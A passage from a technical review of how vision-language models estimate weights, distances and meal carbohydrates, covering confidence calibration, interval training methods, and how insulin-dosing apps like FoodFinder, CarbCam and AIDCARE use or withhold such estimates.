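If an app asks for another photograph from a different angle, agreement between the estimates doesn't show that they are right, because a model that assumes a saucepan is the usual size will assume so from every angle. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) asked models for the distance between the same two marked regions in 2 to 10 views of a scene, and several models kept giving the same wrong distance. Qwen2-VL-7B gave its most common answer to 40% of all questions and LLaVA-1.6 to 56%, whereas ZoeDepth, a specialised depth program, gave no value more than 1% of the time. Some of this difference is probably due to rounding, but ZoeDepth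 also had a smaller average error than either (4.6 m, compared with 6.4 m and 7.8 m, on a set that includes street scenes).

### Weighing objects for a robot's grip

A robot has to choose how hard to grip an object before it can feel the weight. In the simplest friction model, a gripper with two fingers holds an object of mass m if each finger presses with a force of at least

N = m × g ÷ (2μ)

where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient between finger and object. With μ at 0.5, a 400 g mug needs 3.9 newtons per finger. If the robot thinks the mug weighs 200 g and applies the minimum force, it presses with 2 newtons and the mug slips. If it thinks a light paper cup weighs 400 g, it may crush it.

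Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQuantAgent*, tried to improve such weight estimates by adding visual aids to the pictures. They filmed about 300 graspable objects, half of them under 80 g, with an iPhone whose laser sensor (LiDAR) measures depth. They weighed most of the objects on a digital scale. The vision-language model first looks at the object and chooses which aids it wants. Software then produces them, and the model estimates the weight from the original and added pictures together. It can choose from three aids:

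- a box around the target object, so that the model doesn't weigh its neighbours;
- scale marks showing the object's width and height, calculated from the laser depth and the camera's focal length;
- cross-sections from three directions, which an image generator draws as a guess at what is inside.

The researchers scored each estimate by dividing the smaller of the true and estimated weights by the larger, so a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the estimate was wrong by a factor of two.

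| Pictures given to the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.721 | 0.778 |
| With a box | 0.747 | 0.806 |
| With scale marks | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| With cross-sections | 0.738 | 0.796 |

Every aid helped, but switching to the newer model helped more than any of them. The scale marks, the only aid that adds a real measurement, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its smallest gain. Perhaps it already estimated the size of these small objects well, and most of its remaining error came from the material or hollow interiors.

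One published answer shows how a model's uncertainty can be lost from its final estimate. Without aids, the model estimated the weight of a pair of kitchen tongs, starting from a standard length of 25 to 30 cm. It put the volume at 90 to 110 cubic centimetres and the density of the likely plastics at 1.1 to 1.5 g per cubic centimetre. Those volume and density ranges imply a weight of 99 to 165 g, but the model picked one value from each and answered 0.12 kg. The prompt had asked for one number, so the robot would not receive the range.

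The aids can also introduce errors. Laser light passes through glass, so the sensor may measure the distance to whatever is behind the glass. If a glass is 40 cm away and the sensor measures 50 cm, the scale marks will be 25% too long, which makes the estimated volume 95% too large. The generated cross-sections sometimes contained objects that don't exist, which made the weight estimate too high.

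In a demonstration with a real robot arm, an older method based on 3D reconstruction made the grip too weak to lift the object, while PhysQuantAgent's estimate led to a stable grasp. This is encouraging, but a demonstration can't show how often grasps fail. PhysQuantAgent also gives no interval with its estimate. With an interval, a robot could grip a sturdy object firmly enough for the upper end of the range, and start with a lighter grip on a fragile one while checking for slip.

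### Estimates that come with a range

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Phys2Real*, did give a robot an uncertainty to work with. They asked GPT-5 where the centre of mass of a T-shaped block lay and how uncertain it was, using several photographs and repeated queries. They averaged the uncertainties that GPT-5 stated, because the spread of its answers could be small when the answers were wrong. The robot then pushed the block and estimated the centre of mass from how it moved. It combined the two estimates with

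combined = (θ₁ ÷ σ₁² + θ₂ ÷ σ₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the estimates and σ₁ and σ₂ their uncertainties, so the more certain estimate counts for more.

When a metal weight was near the top of the block, GPT-5 estimated 4.0 cm with an uncertainty of 1.4 cm, and the true value was 6.1 cm. If pushing the block then gave an estimate of 7.0 cm with an uncertainty of 0.7 cm, the combined estimate would be 6.4 cm. If GPT-5 had given an uncertainty of only 0.3 cm, the combined estimate would be 4.5 cm, because the evidence from pushing would have had little effect.

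The robot moved this block to its target in 5% of trials with GPT-5's estimate alone, 14% with pushing alone and 57% with both. With the true value, it succeeded in 90%. Each method had 21 trials, and a few objects aren't enough to tell whether GPT-5's uncertainties are calibrated. But the results show that an inaccurate visual estimate can be useful when it comes with a reasonable uncertainty and the robot can gather more evidence.

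Size estimates based on an object's category can also become more precise when a scene contains many familiar objects. *UniMetric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 3D reconstructions of videos, which often get shapes roughly right but not their real size. It uses a vision-language model to estimate a plausible height range for each familiar object, such as 1.5 to 1.7 m for a compact SUV. If the SUV is 0.8 units tall in the reconstruction, one unit must be between 1.88 and 2.13 m. If the scene also contains a door that is one unit tall and probably 2.0 to 2.1 m in reality, one unit must be between 2.0 and 2.1 m to fit both objects.

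In a test on 193 recordings where the objects' relative heights were known exactly, the scale estimated from a single sighting of an object was off by 4.5 to 7.2% on average. Using up to 50 sightings reduced the error to 1.1 to 2.2%. More sightings wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as height ranges that are too low for every car. Yang and colleagues used the ranges as the model gave them and scored the resulting scale, so the test doesn't show how often a range contained the true height.

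Many 3D reconstruction programs also produce a confidence for every pixel, from which intervals can be computed. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checked seven such programs on 13 datasets. Pixels with lower confidence tended to have larger errors, but the errors were typically 2.4 times as large as the confidence implied, and the mismatch was largest where confidence was highest. For the five programs trained on true geometry, nominal 90% intervals typically contained the true point only 29% to 71% of the time.

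Deng and colleagues corrected the uncertainties with a formula that has two constants, a and b, fitted to images with known geometry:

corrected uncertainty = a × (original uncertainty)^b

This brought coverage close to 90% over a whole dataset, but coverage was still more than five percentage points off in about two thirds of individual scenes.

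## Training vision models to say how sure they are

Deng and colleagues used a fitted formula to correct the confidence of 3D reconstruction programs afterwards. Developers can also train a model to state accurate confidence itself. Qwen's stated chance of being within 50 g and the confidence scores in Street's study both did little to separate good estimates from bad ones, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Training has greatly improved stated confidence on questions with one right answer, such as geometry problems with a diagram. Estimates in grams differ from such answers because they are almost always wrong by some amount.

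In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of ten models without such training. Most had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 on most tests. OpenAI's o3 did much better. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions about images from many subjects, its ECE was 0.047, compared with 0.321 for GPT-4.1. Xuan and colleagues credit o3's ability to reason with images, but that can't be the whole explanation, because o4-mini reasons in the same way and had an ECE of 0.388 on a set of visual maths problems.

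### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, argue that a single confidence score mixes two kinds of mistake. A model may misread the picture, or it may read the picture correctly and then reason badly. Their models therefore describe the picture, reason to an answer, and give the description and the reasoning separate scores from 0 to 10. Dividing by ten gives c_v for the description and c_r for the reasoning, and the overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

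confidence = 2 × c_v × c_r ÷ (c_v + c_r)

The harmonic mean of scores of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.6. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, which makes sense when a mistake in either part can make the answer wrong.

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, a formula gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The core of the formula comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which introduced it for text models:

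reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. If it always states 100%, the squared term gives an average penalty of 0.30. If it always states 70%, the average penalty is 0.21, and no other number gives a smaller one. Without the first term, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. With it, a model that states its true chance p of being right gets an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases as the model is right more often.

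Xiao and colleagues also wanted to reward c_v directly, but they had no labels showing which descriptions were right. As a substitute, they cover 80% of the picture at random and measure how much the model's word probabilities for the same description change. They call the change D. A large D suggests that the description came from the picture and not from habit. They also measure the entropy H of the word probabilities, which is low when the model strongly prefers one word at each step. The visual certainty is then

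log D − log H

They rescale this to a value between 0 and 1 within each batch of training examples, and the reward falls as the squared difference between c_v and that value grows. When an attempt does worse than average, training also penalizes the most uncertain words in its description slightly more.

Because of the rescaling, a value of 0.5 means a description is about average for its batch, not that it has a 50% chance of being right. Visual certainty still separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746, in a test where Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions. But it would probably miss the errors that matter most for portion sizes. If a model described Street's sandwich as "two slices of white bread", visual certainty would be high even though the thickness of the bread was unknown. The model would give each word a high probability, and covering the photograph would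 change those probabilities a lot.

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 questions and tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly visual maths and science problems. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098, compared with 0.167 for the same model trained with the single-score reward. AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763, which means the scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better than before. The results were uneven across benchmarks, and the trained model still had an ECE of 0.335 on MMMU-Pro.

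Better answers account for much of the fall in ECE. The untrained model was right 52% of the time, so an ECE of 0.421, nearly all of it overconfidence, implies that it stated about 94% confidence on average. The trained model was right 73% of the time. If it had still stated 94%, its ECE would have been about 0.21, which accounts for two thirds of the fall from 0.421 to 0.098. Better answers can't explain the rise in AUROC, though, because a constant confidence score would leave it at 0.5.

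Splitting the score in two barely reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by itself, from 0.167 to 0.164. Rewarding the visual score brought ECE down to 0.121, and the extra push against uncertain words also helped.

In the most convincing test, Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from a set of maths problems. The untrained model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70, although it could no longer see what the questions were about. The trained model's fell from 0.83 to 0.22.

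### Whether the score reflects the reasoning

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's confidence responds to what it has just written. They split each response into description, reasoning and answer, replaced one part with a different version, and compared the model's probabilities for each possible confidence score before and after. Replacing the description left these probabilities nearly unchanged in about 40% of comparisons for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, and in 82–90% after VL-Calibration. When the answer was replaced, the share nearly unchanged rose from 58–72% to 78–89%. Replacing the reasoning changed the probabilities more often, but the share nearly unchanged still rose from 18–23% to 34–48%.

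The trained model wrote phrases that express doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", in 57% of its responses. Its confidence did not consistently drop after these phrases. This is weak evidence of a fault, since a model that stops and corrects a mistake should become more confident.

Two further tests measure the average change in the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. One hides the model's whole response from it just before it gives its confidence score. The other compares its confidence in a sound response with its confidence in a copy that contains one planted error. The table shows averages over ten benchmarks.

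| | 4B, untrained | 4B, trained | 8B, untrained | 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| Confidence with its response visible, minus confidence with it hidden | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| Confidence in the sound response, minus confidence in the flawed one | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

A perfectly calibrated model would score about zero on this test, though Yang and colleagues treat the negative values in the third row as a sign that training made the problem worse. Suppose a model gets half its answers right. Without its reasoning, it gives every answer 50% confidence. With its reasoning, it gives the right answers 90% and the wrong ones 10%. It has used its reasoning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but its average confidence is 50% both times, so it scores zero.

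The planted errors are a better test, because the version with the error is always worse. The trained models lowered their confidence by only five or six points. The small drop is partly reasonable, since an error planted in the description or the reasoning left the correct final answer in place. Even so, a model trained to score its own description should give a lower score to one with a false number or colour, yet errors in the description lowered confidence the least.

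With an AUROC of about 0.76, the scores can still be useful. The model has the question and the image when it gives its score, so it may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. A carbohydrate app could use the scores to decide which meals to ask the user about. The scores would be much less likely to reveal an error in a particular answer, such as counting four slices of bread where the model usually counts two. Repeating the query would be a better check for such errors.

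### Reading the probabilities inside the model

Developers who run an open model themselves can ignore its stated confidence and use the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* tested this on 100 food photographs, damaged in six ways at three strengths, with four dish names to choose from for each. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout, even when severe low light cut its accuracy from 99% to 22%. The word probabilities were a far better guide to whether an answer was right in most conditions, but in severe low light they hardly fell either, and their AUROC dropped to 0.62.

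On undamaged photographs, the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal probabilities, but this large gap depends on a single wrong answer. With severe glare, there were 13 wrong answers, and the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.91 respectively.

A follow-up paper, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), compared three versions of the model on the same kinds of damage. Two of them store each parameter in 4 bits to save memory.

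| Version | Correct answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 90% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 89% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 94% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Compressing the small model barely affected its answers but made its internal probabilities much less informative. Ferdous then set each 4-bit version's threshold so that it would answer for 90% of the undamaged photographs, and kept that threshold for the damaged ones. Under severe glare, the larger model answered 44% of the questions and got them all right. The smaller one answered 65% and gave wrong answers to 12% of all the questions.

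In low light, the same 16-bit model was right 22% of the time in the first study and 60% of the time in the follow-up. The follow-up also accepted correct answers that weren't in the requested format, so part of the sharp drop in accuracy in the first study may have come from the scoring.

All of these questions asked for the name of a dish, not an amount. Internal probabilities may be less reliable for numbers, as LLaVA-1.5's confident miscount of the baseball players suggests. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same, so developers have to test answers and confidence separately.

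### Right or wrong, and wrong by how much

VL-Calibration could be adapted to carbohydrate estimates by counting any estimate within 10 g as correct. An estimate 11 g off would then get the same reward as one 60 g off. Suppose a model correctly reports a 60% chance that its estimate is within 10 g for each of two meals. When it misses that range, it overestimates the first meal by 12 g and the second by 60 g. At 1 unit of insulin per 10 g, the user risks 1.2 surplus units with the first meal and 6 with the second, but the app would show "60%" for both.

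Some researchers already train models with partial credit for estimates close to the true value. *RemoteAgent* (2026), a system for analysing satellite images, bases the reward for object counts on their relative error and gives none for large errors. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), partial credit worked about as well as an all-or-nothing reward for training a model to read measuring instruments. Both methods score only the estimate, so neither rewards the model for showing how uncertain it is.

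### A trained confidence score for described meals

The closest work on estimating carbohydrates uses written descriptions instead of photographs. In June 2026, Yao Qin of the University of California, Santa Barbara, presented the tool NutriBench to the American Diabetes Association. Users describe a meal in their own words and get a carbohydrate breakdown with a confidence score. According to AJMC's *AI Reshaping Diabetes Care From Nutrition to Clinical Decisions* (2026), the tool uses reinforcement learning, and Qin called the score essential for safe use in insulin dosing. The article gives no figures on how well the score is calibrated.

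Qin's group published a method in July that is probably related to the tool. Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, make use of a second network, called a critic, which learns during training to predict the reward that an answer will receive. If the reward depends on the size of the error, the critic's prediction can serve as a confidence score. Apart from a constant factor, one version of the reward is

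reward = exp(−error² ÷ (2 × 10²))

with the error in grams. An error of 7.5 g earns 0.75, one of 20 g earns 0.14 and one of 30 g earns almost nothing.

On 4,826 meal descriptions, this training reduced the average error of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 15.4 to 10.4 g. To test the confidence scores, Dhaliwal and colleagues removed the least confident estimates step by step and compared the error of the rest with the error under a perfect ranking. The gap was 2.6 for the critic and between 4.0 and 4.8 for the same model's stated confidence and word probabilities. The critic also had the smallest gap on meals described in five languages other than English, although the average error there was 24.6 g.

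These results show that the critic ranks estimates well, but not how wide a range should be. A predicted reward of 0.61 for a meal could mean that the model is always 10 g off, or that it is exactly right 61% of the time and far off otherwise.

A second version of the reward is the negative of the error in grams, so its critic predicts how large the error will be. A developer could use that prediction to scale a conformal margin, giving wider ranges to meals with larger predicted errors. Dhaliwal and colleagues don't test this or report interval coverage.

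The training method also affected how often a model gave estimates when the request didn't call for one. After ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples of carbohydrate counting, a smaller Qwen model treated 73% of 500 unrelated requests as meals. When asked for a limerick about a video-game fan, for example, it reported that the limerick contained 23.53 g of carbohydrate. With the first version of the critic method, the share of unrelated requests treated as meals was 7.6%.

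### Rewarding a range or a distribution

To get honest ranges, a developer needs a reward that is highest on average when the model's range matches the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The interval score meets this requirement for the two ends of a range. *Beyond Binary Rewards* describes scoring every possible answer as generally impractical when there are very many. For numbers, a handful of sampled answers can stand in for the whole distribution, so there is no need to score every possible answer.

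Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, sample 12 answers to each question and score them as a group:

reward = −(average distance from the true value) + ½ × (average distance between answers)

This is the negative of the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure. The first term rewards answers close to the truth, and the second stops the answers from bunching together when the truth is uncertain. Suppose that, among cheese sandwiches that look the same in a photograph, half contain 28 g of carbohydrate and half contain 40 g.

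| The model's answers | Reward if the truth is 28 g | Reward if the truth is 40 g | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 28 g | 0 | −12 | −6 |
| always 34 g | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| half 28 g, half 40 g | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| half 10 g, half 70 g | −15 | −15 | −15 |

The model earns the most reward by giving both plausible figures equally often, and the reward penalizes it heavily for spreading its answers too far. With a reward based only on squared error, it would do best by always answering 34 g, so repeated queries would show no uncertainty.

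Each answer's reward is the amount by which it improves the group's score. In an example from Park and colleagues, with the numbers multiplied by ten to suit a meal, the true value is 50 g and the answers are 30, 40 and 80 g. The 80 g answer is further from the truth than the 30 g answer, but it receives 3.6 rather than 1.1 because it is the only answer above the true value.

Park and colleagues report better-calibrated uncertainty and smaller errors than with ordinary training, but they tested the method on artificial data, computer code and molecules, not images. If it also worked for photographs, the spread of answers across repeated queries would be a much better guide to error, because the model would have learned to vary its answers when it could not distinguish thick bread from thin. An app would still have to send several queries per meal.

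The nearest example of trained intervals for a number estimated from an image is *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models* (Schneider and Bell, 2026), which estimates when artworks were made, using 6,000 works from 1401 to 2000. Schneider and Bell left the vision models unchanged and trained small separate programs on the models' internal representation of each picture. One program predicts the middle estimate and two others predict the ends of an 80% interval. For the upper end, the penalty is 9 points for a prediction ten years too early and 1 point for one ten years too late, so the program learns to predict a year late enough that only about one work in ten was made after it. A conformal step then widens the intervals.

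The same method could produce intervals for food weight, and there are enough labelled pictures for a first attempt. Nutrition5k and FSC-147 together offer about 11,000 labelled examples, close to the 12,000 questions VL-Calibration needed. Making the intervals reliable on other kinds of pictures would be harder, because a model learns the right width only for the kind it trains on. Schneider and Bell warn that their programs may be picking up how museums collected and digitised art as well as when artists made it. A model trained on one cafeteria's dishes could likewise learn how uncertain to be about that cafeteria's food and camera, and its intervals could fail elsewhere, as Lian's did.

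## When insulin apps show a number, a range or no estimate

An app's designer has to decide what to do with a confidence score, even a well-trained one. The app can show one figure, show a range, ask for more information or decline to estimate. FoodFinder, CarbCam and AIDCARE all estimate carbohydrates from meal photographs for people who take insulin. All three normally show a figure, and they differ mainly in what the user has to do before it is used to set a dose.

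### FoodFinder's badge and filled-in field

taylorpatterson-T1D (2026), in *FoodFinder AI-powered & barcode food identification for carb entry*, describes an add-on for Loop, an open-source app for automated insulin delivery on the iPhone. The user photographs a plate, and a commercial model of the user's choice estimates the carbohydrate. FoodFinder writes the figure into Loop's carbohydrate field, where the user can change it before confirming. It never delivers insulin by itself. A badge shows a confidence between 20% and 97%, and low scores get a visual warning.

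*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) sets out two conditions that a confidence badge has to meet. Higher scores must go with fewer errors, and scores must fall when the picture contains less evidence. Models without special training often fail both. In Street's study, stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy, and Qwen2-VL-2B stayed nearly 90% confident even when low light made its answers much less accurate. If the badge repeats the model's own score, a meal marked 90% may be no safer to dose from than one marked 70%.

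A later version of FoodFinder added a range beside the estimate, such as 42–58 g, which is ±16% for an estimate of 50 g. According to the code history, the range comes from "CV data", which probably means the coefficient of variation among repeated answers. The same percentage around Claude's estimate of 28 g for the cheese sandwich would give 23.5 to 32.5 g, which is below the 40 g in the bread. taylorpatterson-T1D attaches no probability to the range, so users can't tell whether it should contain the true value for half of all meals or for nine in ten.

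Some errors arise after the model has answered. One version of FoodFinder added up the servings of each food on a plate (for example, two of salmon, one of egg and three of potatoes) and treated the sum as the number of plates, which inflated all the nutrition values. No confidence score from the model could have revealed this error, which taylorpatterson-T1D fixed.

LoopInsights, a related feature that suggests changes to pump settings, has stricter rules for confidence. It caps the confidence of a suggested carbohydrate ratio at "low" if the user has logged fewer than five meals. If the model's reasoning includes a statement that the data are insufficient but its confidence is medium or high, LoopInsights drops the suggestion. FoodFinder could do the same for photographs, for example by capping the score when nothing in the picture shows the scale.

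*04 User Features* advertised "0.1g Accuracy" for insulin dosing with FoodFinder's predecessor, which appears in LoopKit's *Pull requests* in July 2025. That can only refer to the number of decimal places, since ChatGPT-5's average error from photographs was about 9 to 12 g. GitHub shows that taylorpatterson-T1D's request to add FoodFinder itself to the main version of Loop was closed without being merged.

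### CarbCam's checks and its single correction factor

According to *How does CarbCam work?*, by the software company 10BE, its app CarbCam compares low-confidence estimates with nutrition databases but skips this check for high-confidence ones. Street's results for Claude, one of the models CarbCam supports, don't show that high confidence indicates a good estimate, so they give no reason to skip the check.

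Even a low score seems to do little for the person about to eat. The comparison runs in the background, and its correction is saved for the next time someone submits the same or a similar photograph. A database also can't show how thick a slice of bread is.

Street advises users to send a photograph three to five times and compare the answers. In CarbCam, the answers would normally match exactly, however unsure the model was, because the app returns the saved result when it recognises an identical or very similar photograph.

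Users can also correct the estimates themselves. 10BE's *CarbCam* describes a slider that multiplies every carbohydrate estimate by a personal factor of 50 to 100%. At 80%, it would turn the sandwich's 28 g into 22 g. 10BE offers the slider for estimates that are consistently too high or too low, but it can't raise low ones because the factor stops at 100%. One advantage of this limit is that the slider can't increase a dose.

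A single factor also can't correct errors that differ between foods. Lian's model estimated white rice at 0.36 times its true weight and saltine crackers at 3.8 times. Halving both estimates would still leave the crackers at 1.9 times their true weight, and it would lower the rice to 0.18 times. Lian's corrections from one weighed portion suggest that a separate factor for each food would work better.

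10BE's help page does give typical deviations by type of food: ±5% for packaged products, ±20% for clear portions such as rice or bread, ±30% for stews and casseroles, and ±40% or more for very unusual dishes. If the app showed these with the result, a stew estimated at 60 g of carbohydrate would appear as 42 to 78 g, or 4.2 to 7.8 units of insulin at 1 unit per 10 g. A typical deviation is much narrower than a 90% interval, though. Claude's estimate for the sandwich was 30% too low, although bread is in the ±20% group.

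Saving a meal in CarbCam doesn't affect insulin delivery, but sharing it can. 10BE's *FAQ AID Systems* explains that on Android, the share button can open the dose calculator of AAPS, another open-source insulin delivery app, with the values already filled in. On the iPhone, Loop, iAPS and a similar app called Trio need a patch that the user installs. 10BE's sample message for the iPhone contains values for carbohydrate, fat and protein, but no range or confidence. A dose calculator that receives only a carbohydrate value of 60 g can't treat a doubtful estimate differently from a reliable one.

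### AIDCARE's confirmation before the dose

AIDCARE goes further than the other two and suggests a dose. In *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation*, Velombe, Bayraktar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise 40 kinds of Turkish food. It identified the food correctly in 94.9% of the test photographs. Google's Gemini then estimates the weight of the portion, and a food table supplies the carbohydrate per 100 g. The user has to confirm or correct both the food and the weight before AIDCARE shows a dose.

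Confirmation matters because the network always picks one of its 40 foods, even for a dish that isn't among them. Most people can spot a wrong label, such as "kebab" for a soup, but they will find it much harder to judge whether a portion weighs 150 g or 220 g, and may accept the figure.

Gemini's average error in weight was 12.3 g. For rice with 28.6 g of carbohydrate per 100 g, that is 3.5 g of carbohydrate, or about a third of a unit of insulin at 1 unit per 10 g. The 12.3 g error is a very good result, since Liao and Li found errors of 24 to 36 g per food for leading models on cafeteria dishes. Velombe and colleagues note that their study underrepresented complex mixed meals. Their conclusion gives an error of "around 10–15 g" for carbohydrate, but they measured the error in food weight.

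The dose formula introduces another risk:

dose = the smaller of the maximum dose and (carbohydrate ÷ ICR + correction)

AIDCARE calculates the correction in the usual way but sets it to zero when glucose is below the target. It also ignores insulin still active from earlier doses. Suppose someone with a ratio of 1 unit per 10 g of carbohydrate, a sensitivity of 40 mg/dL per unit and a target of 100 mg/dL is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. Their glucose is 70 mg/dL and they have 1 unit still active. The standard formula gives 6 − 0.75 − 1 = 4.25 units, while AIDCARE's gives 6. Overestimating the carbohydrate by 17.5 g would also add 1.75 units, but here the carbohydrate estimate is exactly right.

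AIDCARE's design includes a low-glucose warning and a maximum dose that clinicians set. Velombe and colleagues plan to make it account for active insulin too. They have tested the software's parts but not its effect on patients' glucose, which they intend to study at Kocaeli Research Hospital in Turkey.

### A rule for withholding the figure

An app could also withhold its estimate, which is called abstention. A simple rule is to show a figure only if the chance that it is within a set tolerance of the true value reaches some threshold.

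If the 90% interval runs from the estimate divided by 1.35 to the estimate times 1.35, and the distribution is log-normal, the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(1.35) ÷ 1.645 = 0.182. With a tolerance of 10 g, an estimate of 60 g allows true values between 50 and 70 g. On the logarithmic scale, those limits are 1.00 standard deviations below the estimate and 0.84 above it, so the chance that the true value is within tolerance is about 0.64. For a 20 g snack, it is 0.99. The table gives the chance for other sizes and for a wider interval with a factor of 2.

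| Estimate | Chance of being within 10 g, factor 1.35 | Chance of being within 10 g, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 30 g | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 40 g | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 60 g | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 100 g | 0.42 | 0.19 |

With a threshold of 0.8 and the narrower interval, the app would show figures up to about 43 g and withhold the rest. With the wider interval, it would withhold even the 20 g snack. The average child in Amorim and colleagues' simulations could tolerate an error of just under 7 g. If the tolerance is 7 g, the chance that a 40 g estimate is within it falls from 0.83 to 0.67, so the app could show a figure for an adult but withhold it for a child given the same photograph.

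To set the threshold, a designer has to compare the harm of a bad figure with the harm of showing none. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing errors against refusals. If p is the chance that the figure is good, showing it is better when

p > 1 − (cost of refusing ÷ cost of a bad figure)

A threshold of 0.8 is right if a bad figure does five times as much harm as a refusal. Overestimates can do more immediate harm than underestimates, so the rule could also treat the two separately. If the app shows 60 g, there is a 16% chance that the figure is more than 10 g too high. Showing 53 g instead cuts that chance to 3%, but raises the chance that the figure is more than 10 g too low from 20% to 39%.

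The rule fails if the interval is wrong. If a model mistakes a 60 g meal for 30 g and reports an uncertainty factor of 1.35, the app calculates a 93% chance of success and shows 30 g. Models tend to underestimate large meals, so the app will show estimates for some of the meals where it is most important to show none.

### Fewer answers and fewer errors

Raising the threshold lowers the number of bad figures by lowering the number of figures. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) calls the share of questions answered "coverage" and the share of those answers that are wrong "risk". (To avoid confusion with the coverage of intervals, the share answered is called the answer rate below.)

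Suppose an app with the narrower interval is given 100 meals, 20 of each size in the table. If it gives an estimate for every meal, about 24 estimates will be bad, meaning off by more than 10 g. With a threshold of 0.8, it gives estimates for 60 meals, and about 5 are bad. With a threshold of 0.9, it gives estimates for 40, and about 2 are bad. Going from no threshold to 0.8 removes about 19 bad estimates but also about 21 good ones.

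A better confidence score lets an app answer more often at the same error rate. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) had a vision-language model return close-up crops of the parts of the picture it relied on. They trained a small second model to judge whether the answer was right, whether the crops showed the relevant part of the picture and whether they supported the answer. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Pro could answer without exceeding a chosen error rate. The middle method also used a trained second model, but that model judged only whether the answer was right.

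| Test | Correct if it always answers | Permitted error rate | Answer rate, stated confidence | Answer rate, correctness only | Answer rate, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 94.3% | 5% | 88.3% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k | 90.1% | 1% | 0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| AdVQA | 81.4% | 10% | 0% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 63.2% | 5% | 0% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| VizWiz | 43.6% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 8.1% |

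An answer rate of 0% means that even the most confident answers were wrong too often, so no confidence threshold would have worked. VizWiz is perhaps the closest to everyday phone photographs, because its questions come from blind people. With a perfect confidence score, Gemini could answer about 55% of those questions at a 20% error rate, because the 43.6% it gets right would make up 80% of its answers. SIEVES reached an answer rate of only 8.1%.

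Simpler questions can require many refusals too. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tested 1,440 claims about whether an object was in a picture, half of them true and half false. To keep errors at or below 5%, the system could assert only 18% of the claims. Allowing 20% errors raised this to only 40%. These figures are optimistic because the thresholds were fitted to the same claims. Examining the image again raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88, a modest gain that still supports gathering more evidence before refusing.

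The most accurate model may also not be the best for deciding when to withhold an estimate. In Dhaliwal and colleagues' tests on meal descriptions, ordinary fine-tuning gave lower average errors than their critic method, but its confidence scores were poor predictors of error size. The critic method might therefore be better for an app that can abstain, even if ordinary fine-tuning might be better for one that always answers.

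### What people do after a refusal

When an app gives no estimate, the person still has to choose a dose. If the errors in people's own carbohydrate estimates follow a bell curve, an average error of 21 g, as in Baumgartner and colleagues' test on unfamiliar hospital meals, would put about 30% of guesses within 10 g of the true amount. An average error of 9 g, roughly what adults managed with their own meals of 20 to 60 g, would put 62% within 10 g.

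The app's 60 g estimate has a 64% chance of being that close. At a restaurant, withholding it would leave the user with their own guess, which has a 30% chance, so showing the estimate is better even though 64% is below the threshold. For a familiar breakfast, the two chances are nearly equal. Asking whether the user knows the meal therefore makes more sense than applying a fixed threshold.

Refusing to give an estimate could also push people to worse methods. AJMC reports that Yao Qin, the developer of NutriBench, who has type 1 diabetes, often decides to "just do a random guess" instead of looking up each food. Others might paste the photograph into a general-purpose chatbot, where the insulin app's designer can't add a range, a check or a limit.

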